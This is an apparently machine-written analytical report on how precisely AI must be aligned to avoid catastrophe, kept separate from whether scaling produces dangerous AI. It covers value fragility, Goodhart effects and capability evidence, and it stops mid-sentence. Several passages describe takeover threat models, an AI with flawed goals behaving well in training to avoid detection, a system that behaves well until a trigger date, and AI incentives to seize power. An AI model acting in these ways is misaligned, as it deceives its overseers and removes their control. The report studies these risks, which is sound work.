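# How Exactly Must AI Be Aligned? Error Tolerance and Its Independence from the Scaling Question

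## What are the two questions, and why are they separate?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers, or humanity more broadly, want. The phrase dates from around 2016, when researchers used it for a worry about future systems far more capable than people, and its use has since spread. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three uses. A system may count as aligned because it reliably does the task a user sets, because its use does not worsen harmful social trends, or because it does not push the world towards outcomes people would reject, above all an AI takeover. Arguments about catastrophe concern takeover and what follows it. A chatbot that misquotes a source has failed at its task, but that failure matters to these arguments only as a clue to the risk of takeover.

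Arguments about AI catastrophe often conflate two questions. The scaling question is whether scaling alone (more computing power, more data and larger models, with broadly the present training methods) is enough to produce AI capable of causing a catastrophe. "Catastrophe" covers human extinction, permanent loss of human control, and loss of most of the future's value. The precision question is how precisely such an AI must be aligned to avoid catastrophe. Error tolerance is the answer to the precision question as a quantity, namely how large an alignment error can be before the outcome becomes catastrophic.

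The scaling question is about what current methods can build, and the precision question is about what happens after someone builds it, whatever the method.

### Proxies, optimisation power and consequentialist goals

Nobody knows how to write down human values in full, so developers train AI systems on a stand-in, or proxy, such as human raters' rankings of a model's answers. "Proxy" also refers to the goal a system ends up pursuing after training, which can differ both from human values and from what the training rewarded.

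How much a flawed proxy matters depends on optimisation power, meaning how strongly an agent can push the world towards the states its goals rank highest. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give this a mathematical form. They start from a probability for every possible state of the world. An agent with no optimisation power leaves those probabilities alone. As its power grows without limit, nearly all the probability gathers on the states that the agent values most. One simple rule with this property sets the new probability of a state x in proportion to

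p(x) · e^(k·g(x))

where p(x) is the starting probability, g(x) is the value the agent gives the state, and k is its optimisation power.

In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, one for each of two approaching trains. The humans value both trains running straight at 0.9, a needless turn by one train at 0.7, a needless turn by the other at 0.4, and a double turn, which ends in a crash, at 0. The agent has the same values except that it gives the crash 1.0. If all four settings start out equally likely, the formula puts the chance of a crash at 25% when k is 0, about 70% when k is 10, and above 99% when k is 50, even though the error in the agent's values stays the same size.

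Suppose the agent instead values the crash correctly at 0 but swaps the values of the two single turns. It is now wrong about two of the four states instead of one, but at high optimisation power it still runs both trains straight, as the humans would like. So the number of things a proxy gets wrong is a poor guide to the harm it will do. In this example, the damage comes from an error that changes which state ranks highest.

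The railway agent has a consequentialist goal, meaning that it judges actions only by their outcomes. Other motives concern the action itself. For example, a system might refuse to throw both switches at once, whatever outcome it expected. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that long-term consequentialist goals may need to be exactly right if a system optimises for them extremely hard, but argues that motives about actions leave more room for error. The precision question may therefore have different answers for different kinds of AI.

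### Four combinations of answers

Treating each question as if it had only two answers gives four cases.

| | Small alignment errors are catastrophic | Large alignment errors are survivable |
|---|---|---|
| **Scaling is enough** | Highest risk. Methods already in use lead to dangerous capability, and alignment that is merely good will not do. | Dangerous capability arrives by the same road, but imperfect alignment may suffice. Risk comes from gross errors and from deliberate misuse. |
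| **Scaling is not enough** | Risk is delayed. It returns in full if another method produces AI of the same capability. | Lowest risk from misalignment. A new method would be needed for the danger to arise, and the target would be broad when it did. |

The table simplifies both questions, since error tolerance is a matter of degree and most people should assign probabilities to the rows and columns instead of picking a cell. The lower row is also easy to misread as safety. For illustration, someone might give scaling a 40% chance of producing dangerous capability this century, and other methods a 50% chance if scaling fails. The total probability of dangerous capability is then 70%. If scaling fails, it drops to 50%, which is a real improvement but still far from zero.

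One of the two reasons to keep the questions separate is that AI could become dangerous by some route other than scaling, and we would still need to ask how well it must be aligned. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyzes a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise doesn't specify how AI becomes powerful, so it could be true even if scaling is not enough. The paper considers the objections that scaling language models cannot produce planning ability and that human-written training data will run out. It replies that these may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few thousand years, which is the period it considers. It also argues that millions of systems of roughly human ability might be enough to endanger humanity if they were in charge of much of the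 economy and of weapons.

A failure of scaling would still matter because it would leave more time for alignment research, though some of that research might not carry over to whatever came next.

Conversely, scaling might succeed completely while alignment tolerates large errors. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a world with many superintelligent systems, all imperfectly trained and none with quite the goals its developers aimed at. Yet a person who heard a description of one system's intentions could not tell whether they belonged to an AI or a human. Events move faster than before, but not obviously in a worse direction. Cappelen and colleagues describe a still looser requirement, in which people could survive alongside AI that was indifferent to them, perhaps because it was absorbed in mathematics or had gone into space. They doubt this would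 happen, because AI systems and people would compete for resources and people would try to keep control of the systems. These are reasons to think the tolerance is small, but they don't bear on whether scaling works.

The two questions are logically independent, meaning that no answer to one contradicts any answer to the other, but evidence can still bear on both. Current methods begin by training a model on a vast amount of human writing. Carlsmith suggests that because the model learns concepts such as honesty early, human-like concepts are more likely to shape its motives too. If so, dangerous AI built by scaling might have smaller alignment errors than dangerous AI built by some unknown method, but this would not settle how large an error people could survive.

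### The missing premise

A short and common argument goes like this: scaling will work; alignment will be imperfect; therefore catastrophe. The conclusion does not follow.

Grace uses d for the distance between an AI's goals and the human goals its training aimed at. Here, t stands for the error tolerance. If alignment is imperfect, d is greater than zero, but catastrophe from misalignment requires d to be greater than t. Inferring catastrophe from imperfect alignment therefore requires a further premise, that t is zero or at least smaller than any error developers can realistically achieve. As Grace observes, the question is "a quantitative one", and nobody knows how small d must be to avoid catastrophe.

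Grace also gives a reason to think that t is above zero. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, so "human values" refers to a region rather than a single point. From one person's point of view, a future determined by an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse in expectation than one determined by some other human's values. This is reassuring only to people who would find that other human's future acceptable. She grants that such a future could be a huge loss for someone whose own values would have produced a far better one.

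Longer versions of the argument include the premise. Grace's own outline of the standard case for risk states it as the claim of value fragility, which is that a future a powerful agent optimises hard for slightly different values is worth little by the original ones. The short version leaves out other premises too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists, as separate claims, that some systems will be highly capable, that they will pursue goals consistently over long periods, that some misaligned ones will seek power, that this will permanently disempower humanity, and that disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. But the claim about error tolerance is the easiest to miss, because the word "imperfect" makes it sound as though the claim had already been made.

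Part of the difficulty is what "imperfect" is measured against. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that theoretical work often compares an AI's results with the best achievable, though results below the best can still be beneficial. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. Orthogonal value is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, as if the improvements they have made to the world had never happened. An outcome below baseline is harmful, and it is more catastrophic the further it falls from baseline towards orthogonal value.

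Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 100, the baseline without the AI 60, and the orthogonal outcome 0. An AI that delivers 70 falls short of perfection but leaves people better off than they would have been without it. One that delivers 58 does minor harm, comparable to a robot knocking over a vase, to use the paper's example. One that delivers 5 destroys nearly everything of value. All three AIs are imperfectly aligned, and the short argument does not distinguish between them.

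### What "exactly right" can mean

The demand that alignment be exactly right can apply to a system's goals, to its behaviour in every case, or to its alignment over time. An argument for one of these demands does not automatically support another.

The demand for exactly right goals is about what a system is trying to bring about, and neither good goals nor good behaviour guarantees the other. A railway agent with perfect values can still misread a signal and cause a crash. A system with bad goals might behave well throughout training because it has learned that doing so keeps those goals from being found out.

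The demand for right behaviour in every case is about reliability. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be enough at scale, because a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. If each use has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. Reducing that chance below 1% requires a failure rate of about one in a hundred million.

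These figures count failures of any kind, including minor ones such as wrong invoices, and even thousands of those would not amount to a catastrophe. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, p has to be the chance of a failure that nobody can undo, and N the number of occasions on which such a failure is possible. Carlsmith makes a related point about image recognition: a model that sorts pictures of cats can be useful without matching human judgement on every conceivable image. On his account, safety depends on what a system does with the dangerous opportunities it actually meets. That is a much weaker demand than perfection everywhere, but it may still be severe if such opportunities are common, or if thousands of copies of one model share a flaw and fail together.

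The demand for lasting alignment concerns change over time, since a system that is well aligned at release may drift later as it learns or as its developers retrain it. Großmann adds that competition may favour behaviour that improves a system's performance or persistence at the expense of its alignment. Alignment techniques may also stop working on more capable successors. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* therefore includes in any safety goal a separate component for how confident one wants to be that the techniques will keep working as capability rises. The essay calls this component "scaling", but whether safety techniques scale is a different question from whether scaling produces dangerous AI. The essay's target does not include any assurance that the techniques would keep working up to the physical limits of intelligence.

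### Three grades of catastrophe

How much precision people need also depends on what they are trying to avoid.

To avoid extinction, people need an AI that has no sufficient reason to kill them. It does not have to share their values or wish them well. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI systems that take over the Earth and leave humanity to live in something like a wildlife refuge, which would count as a success if the only goal were avoiding extinction.

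Permanent loss of human control is a different failure, and accurate goals alone do not prevent it. Carlsmith notes that an AI with perfect long-term consequentialist values would have much the same incentive to take over as one with flawed values, because control would help it achieve its goals in either case. Preventing this kind of catastrophe requires a system that declines to seize power, which depends more on how it acts than on what future it considers ideal. Authors disagree about whether losing control is catastrophic in itself. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as existential risks, but not the mere loss of political control, in which AI governs while leaving people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

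Most of the future's value can be lost even if everyone survives. An AI might keep people safe and comfortable while using nearly all the resources within reach for purposes they would find worthless. If an AI is going to steer the long-term future, avoiding this grade of failure could require the closest match between its values and human ones, and value fragility bears on it most directly. If people stay in charge, the AI's idea of a good future can be much further from theirs, because people decide how the resources are used.

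## Is scaling enough to produce dangerous capability?

### What a scaling law says

The case for scaling rests on a regularity in how language models improve. In the main phase of training, called pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how bad the predictions are: the less probability the model gave to what actually came next, the higher the loss. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text, or the computing power spent on training. When text is plentiful, their formula for parameters is

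L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements. Curves of this shape are called power laws. The small exponent makes each gain expensive. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large. The exponent for data, 0.095, is only a little kinder, since halving the loss that way would take about 1,500 times as much text.

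A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a bigger model and more text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues found that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and text should grow at the same rate. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla learned from four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

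A scaling law is a fit to measurements, and nobody has derived it as a law of nature. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a level of loss that no amount of scaling removes, and warns that the slope can differ from one training regime to another. The formula also predicts loss rather than ability, so it can't be used on its own to determine the loss at which a model becomes able to break into a computer network. Inferring dangerous capability from scaling therefore requires evidence of how loss relates to abilities, which has to come from testing the models.

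### Why "scaling alone" is ambiguous

In 2020, "scaling alone" fairly clearly meant pre-training larger models with more data and compute. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models use more compute at run time to work through a problem before answering, connect them to tools, and keep improving the algorithms. Chinchilla was already an example of algorithmic improvement, since it outperformed Gopher with no extra training compute.

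Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small puzzle games with no instructions, can rise sharply without a larger model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model under different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Run-time reasoning also mattered in the Standard harness, where Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low setting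 to 62.7% at the maximum. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

These results could suggest that scaling is not enough, because much of the gain came from software around the model. They could equally suggest that it is, because nobody retrained Astra between the two tests, so training had already produced most of the ability and the test with the plainer harness did not reveal it.

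It is similarly unclear how much scaling explains the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks investigating the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute" and attributed most of it to AI assistance with research. The finding covers only the speed-up, and ordinary growth in compute may still explain much of the underlying trend. It is also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October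 2026* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

The claim that scaling is enough can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that pre-training ever larger models on ever more text would alone produce dangerous capability. The broad reading is that developers can get there by scaling up all their current methods, including reinforcement learning and run-time compute, without a fundamentally new idea. The broad reading matters more for risk because it describes what companies are doing. Tests of the latest models provide little evidence about the narrow reading, since those models are products of all these methods.

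### What AI systems could do by late 2026

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

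A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks that would take a capable newcomer two hours, not that it works unsupervised for two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time for the same tasks.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the most capable models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the work with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Progress remained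 exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which a computer can supply for code and mathematics but not for the choice of a research direction.

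*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different weakness in the trend. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

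The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it does not depend on a single set of tasks. As Naam notes, it has risen steadily for years, and among the models METR tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. If so, the index is good evidence that progress continues but weaker evidence about whether it is speeding up.

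A general score does not show whether a model can do a particular kind of harm. The most direct evidence about specific harms comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that one version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

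OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI says that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. This is OpenAI's own judgement, but later results are consistent with it. In testing, a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

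### The case for doubt

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that making language models larger will not enable them to plan well in unfamiliar surroundings, because learning to predict text does not teach them how the world responds to actions. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this. Players of its games have to work out the rules and even the goal by experiment. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems. Yet in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. In its notes, it tracked objects, wrote out the games' mechanics as logical rules and planned several moves ahead in its own shorthand.

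That is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems cannot model a new environment. However, the environments are simple, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. A defender of LeCun could also reply that Astra is no longer just a text predictor, because it was built using reinforcement learning and other methods. That may well be correct, but it supports only the denial of the narrow reading. Someone worried about Astra has no reason to feel safer on learning that its training went beyond pre-training.

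A stronger objection, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has pressed for years, is that models are unreliable. They can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones, and long projects give them many chances to fail. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model on one test of factual recall, which subtracts marks for made-up answers, scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that a November version of Astra solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what its user wanted.

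Naam gives the most quantitative version of this objection. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures include an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap is expected, because METR had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and its task times come from people new to the work. But a gap this large suggests that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in an ordinary workplace.

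AI agents' performance at work is nevertheless improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October success rates varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

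Unreliability also limits AI's usefulness more than it limits the harm AI can do, because an employer needs work done properly nearly every time, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. If attempts on the simulated network were independent, a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 would have about a 94% chance of at least one success in three tries. Repetition won't always help this much. METR found that on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Real defenders may also notice a failed attack and respond.

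A third reason for doubt is that progress may slow. The philosopher Toby Ord has stressed how much extra compute each improvement requires, a difficulty already visible in Kaplan's exponents. Reinforcement learning may have postponed the slowdown. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold while raising the total budget by only 9%. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total budget by 5.5. This is why *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

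The argument is sound within its limits, but the slowdown had not appeared in METR's checkable tasks by November 2026. Naam does find that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The predicted slowdown could still appear in 2027, unless AI assistance with research makes up for the rising cost.

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are forecasting different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at a little below 50%. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. A forecaster who expects AI to take decades to match the best people in every profession doesn't necessarily contradict either of them, because an AI could be dangerous long before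 it could do every job. A late forecast for general human-level AI is therefore weak evidence that dangerous capability is far away.

### Dangerous capability without a settled theory

By late 2026 the evidence favours the broad reading, at least in cybersecurity, where methods already in use have produced systems that can do serious damage. Such systems could harm a hospital by attacking its network even if language models never reach general intelligence.

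Serious damage is still well short of extinction or permanent loss of human control. An AI would probably need to carry out long, open-ended plans against human opposition to cause either, and METR's November results look weakest on the judgement this requires. It is reasonable to think that the present package will produce an AI that can do this, or that another idea is needed first. Even if one is needed, that is little reason for complacency, because the labs are also looking for new ideas. Much of the cyber risk also requires no misalignment, because a person can direct an obedient model at a target.

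None of these measurements gives a value for error tolerance. Greater capability may reduce the tolerance, but showing this requires an argument about how an error in an AI's goals leads to harm, which benchmark scores don't provide.

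## Why might a small error in an AI's goals be disastrous?

The best-known argument for a very small error tolerance comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals steering it inherit human morality in detail. He says the full defence is spread across about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts, so any version of the argument with numbered premises is partly a reconstruction.

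### The argument in premises

1. Human value has many dimensions, and losing even one of certain dimensions removes nearly all the worth from the rest.
2. Valuable things rarely appear by accident. They exist because some agent whose goals favour them acts to produce or protect them.
3. A strong optimiser gives up whatever its goals omit, whenever doing so gets it slightly more of what they include.
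4. A powerful AI will optimise the future hard for goals that omit or distort at least one of the crucial dimensions.
5. Afterwards, nobody will have both the wish and the power to restore what is missing.

It follows that the future will contain almost nothing of worth, even if the AI's goals match human values in nearly every other respect.

Premise 4 was added later. The 2009 essay is about any future guided by goals that leave something out, whoever holds them, and it does not predict how developers will build AI.

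Yudkowsky supports the first premise by imagining minds that have almost all human values. One lacks only the human dislike of repetition, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether anyone actually discovers anything or helps anyone, so it produces only the feelings. A third values everything that humans value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that no conscious being enjoys. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last mind is possible.

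Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But he also says that people might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. This concession suggests that a good deal of human value could be absent without ruining everything.

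Yudkowsky thinks most possible optimisers would lack the human desire for novelty for its own sake, so a superintelligence would probably not get bored on its own. It would have reason to explore, as someone new to a town tries several restaurants before settling on the best, but only until further searching stopped being useful. Nor would it conclude that its goals were foolish, because an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.

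Another objection is that strange minds with strange purposes might create something wonderful. Yudkowsky agrees that they might, and says he would welcome a galaxy full of beings he could not understand. But the wish for a varied and surprising future is itself a human value, and an AI without that wish would have no reason to create such a future.

### Extremal Goodhart

The imagined minds each lack something entirely, so the argument needs extremal Goodhart to show that a slight distortion can be as damaging as an omission. Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. In the extremal version, the proxy correlates with what people want across ordinary cases, but the correlation breaks down at extreme values.

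Suppose a gardener has always given her tomato plants between 1 and 4 litres of water a week, and their health follows the rule

health = 10w − w²

where w is the number of litres. Over her range, health rises from 9 to 24, so she concludes that more water is better and builds a machine to deliver as much as possible. If the machine can deliver only 5 litres, health reaches 25, the highest possible score. If it can deliver 10 litres, health falls to 0 and the plants die. The machine's goal is the same in both cases, and so is the error in it. Only the range of available options has changed. In the gardener's experience more water had never lowered health, although each extra litre had helped less than the one before, which was a hint that a peak was near.

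Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, gives a general version of the argument, which he admits is imprecise. Two sets of values may agree closely on the options people normally face but not on the far larger set that a very powerful agent searches. If the agreement disappears completely there, knowing that a world scores highest by the AI's values doesn't help predict its score by human values. The best estimate of that score is then the average for worlds picked at random, which is low because most arrangements of matter contain nothing that anyone would care about.

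This argument depends on the correlation vanishing, not just weakening, and Carlsmith says anyone making it properly would have to explain when and why that happens. It also depends on a random world being bad, but someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with a lifeless world.

Specifying an AI's goals more carefully may not be enough to prevent errors in them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training does not reliably produce a system that pursues the objective its developers wrote down. If that is correct, the consequences of a slightly wrong goal matter a great deal.

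*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two readings of the usual warning about optimising for a wrong goal. The weaker reading is that every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation power, which may differ from goal to goal. The much stronger reading is that a single level of power is dangerous for all wrong goals.

The railway example from the start of the report satisfies only the weaker reading. That agent valued the crash at 1.0 and the best outcome at 0.9, and the chance of a crash passes 99% when the agent's optimisation power, k, reaches about 46. If the agent had valued the crash at 0.91, k would have to reach about 460, and at 0.901, about 4,600. Enough power makes a crash nearly certain however slightly the agent overrates it, but no fixed amount of power is enough for every overrating. Real systems have limited power, so the weaker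 reading does not show that any particular small error will be disastrous in practice.

### Three claims that can come apart

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) separates several claims that people often conflate. His definitions use an agent's values on reflection, roughly the consistent values it would endorse after thinking them through.

- Value fragility, in his version, covers any two agents whose values on reflection differ slightly: a future that one optimises very intensely will by default be worth little to the other.
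- Non-convergence is the claim that agents with slightly different psychologies will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflecting.
- Real-world extreme optimisation is the claim that sophisticated agents with mature technology will actually optimise as intensely as value fragility requires.

Value fragility could be false even if the other two claims are true. Agents might reach different values on reflection and all optimise as hard as they can, yet each care to some extent about how things go by the others' standards. An AI like this would have a reason to leave people a good future while pursuing its own projects. For this to work, Carlsmith notes, its concern for people must be strong enough to affect what it does, it must understand how to help them, and what people want must not take so many resources that a small share would give them almost none of it.

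If non-convergence is false, reflection leads from many different starting points to the same values. An AI that training left with a slightly wrong character could then still reason its way to the right values, which would help even if a slight error in the final values would be ruinous. Carlsmith guesses that small variations on a single person would often converge in this way. But an AI is not a small variation on a person, so it might start outside the range from which reflection leads to human values.

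The remaining possibility is that agents disagree even after reflection, and any of them would ruin the future for the rest if it optimised hard enough, but none of them does. An AI might get nearly everything it wants from modest resources, care mainly about the near future, or have limits on how drastically it acts. Carlsmith thinks it is a substantive assumption that all sophisticated agents will come to maximise a single measure of how good the world is. This assumption is built into the stock example of misaligned AI, the paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The paperclip maximiser also has only one goal, always benefits from more matter, and cares about the distant future as much as about tomorrow. An AI could have badly flawed values without any of these features.

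The paperclip example is also a poor test of slight differences, because making paperclips is very different from promoting human flourishing. Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that people want. Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly skewed idea of each. It is much less obvious how hard this AI would have to optimise before its choices differed radically from those of an AI with the correct ideas.

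### Do learned values fail like written ones?

Grace makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky's imagined minds, each of which completely lacks some human value, such as the dislike of boredom. A person writing down human values from memory might leave one out, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But modern AI learns from examples, and systems trained on photographs of faces almost never produce one without a nose. Their errors are mostly subtle. Grace therefore thinks that deleting a whole value tells us little about what happens when an AI gets many values slightly wrong.

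She also finds it hard to describe a small error that would be catastrophic. An AI that had learned human values from a lot of data might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care slightly too much about satisfaction relative to joy. It isn't clear why either would produce an empty universe. If people also learn many of their values from examples, an AI's errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and more training data should reduce them.

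This is a strong reply to the original examples, but the comparison with faces is imperfect because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, an unrestricted search often produces patterned noise. A network can therefore recognise ordinary photographs correctly and still respond most strongly to a bizarre image. An AI's learned idea of a good world could have the same defect, rating every familiar situation correctly but giving the highest score to something dreadful. Grace's comparison works better for an AI that proposes the kinds of plan people normally approve of than for one that searches every possible plan for the top score.

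Whether an error is small also depends on how it is measured. Two goals could be almost identical in an AI's internal representation but very different by human judgement. Grace's optimism is justified only if errors that are small by the standards of training are also small by human standards. AI's success with images is some evidence that they are, but values might be harder to learn, and it would be difficult to check whether a system had learned them properly.

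Another reply is that the error may not be small. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 interview, Filan gives the example of a system whose goal is to behave well until it is definitely 2023 and then do whatever it likes. It would have passed every test before that date. Grace accepts that this seems a real problem, and in 2022 she wrote that such a system's goals could be just about anything. This is a reason to expect large errors, but it does not settle whether small ones would be disastrous. Someone persuaded by it could agree with Grace that the tolerance for error is generous and still expect a catastrophe.

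Grace also applies her point that human values form a region to individuals. She suggests that one person might arrive at different values depending on chance events during reflection, so a slightly misaligned AI could have the same values as some version of that person. She also describes a larger region of agents who have worse values but behave acceptably because of incentives, as most malicious people do most of the time. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable agents.

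*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* goes further and denies that there is a definite set of true human values to compare a proxy with. Working out a person's values requires choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. If several of these choices are equally defensible, an AI could differ from one account of human values without being wrong. A wider range of goals would then be acceptable, but developers would have no fixed standard for measuring an error.

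### Fragile under what conditions?

Fragility is better understood as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome gets when a powerful agent's goals change slightly and everything else stays the same. Some of this disagreement comes from treating fragility as a property of human values alone, when it also depends on which change is made and how the agent's goals shape events. Suppose developers give two machines the same flawed description of human values. One carries out the highest-scoring plan it can find, while the other chooses at random from the best tenth of the plans a sensible person might consider. The description could be dangerous in the first machine and fairly harmless in the second.

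People can argue about fragility for so long partly because they imagine different situations. Someone who imagines a single AI gaining control overnight and keeping its goals forever will find value much more fragile than someone who imagines many systems that people can retrain. Both could be right about the situation they have in mind.

A defender of the original argument can reply that we still need to know which errors would matter if an agent did pursue its goals to the limit. A toy model gives a partial answer. Start with the best possible world by human standards, and suppose the AI's favourite world differs from it by a small amount δ on each of several features. The loss of value is then roughly

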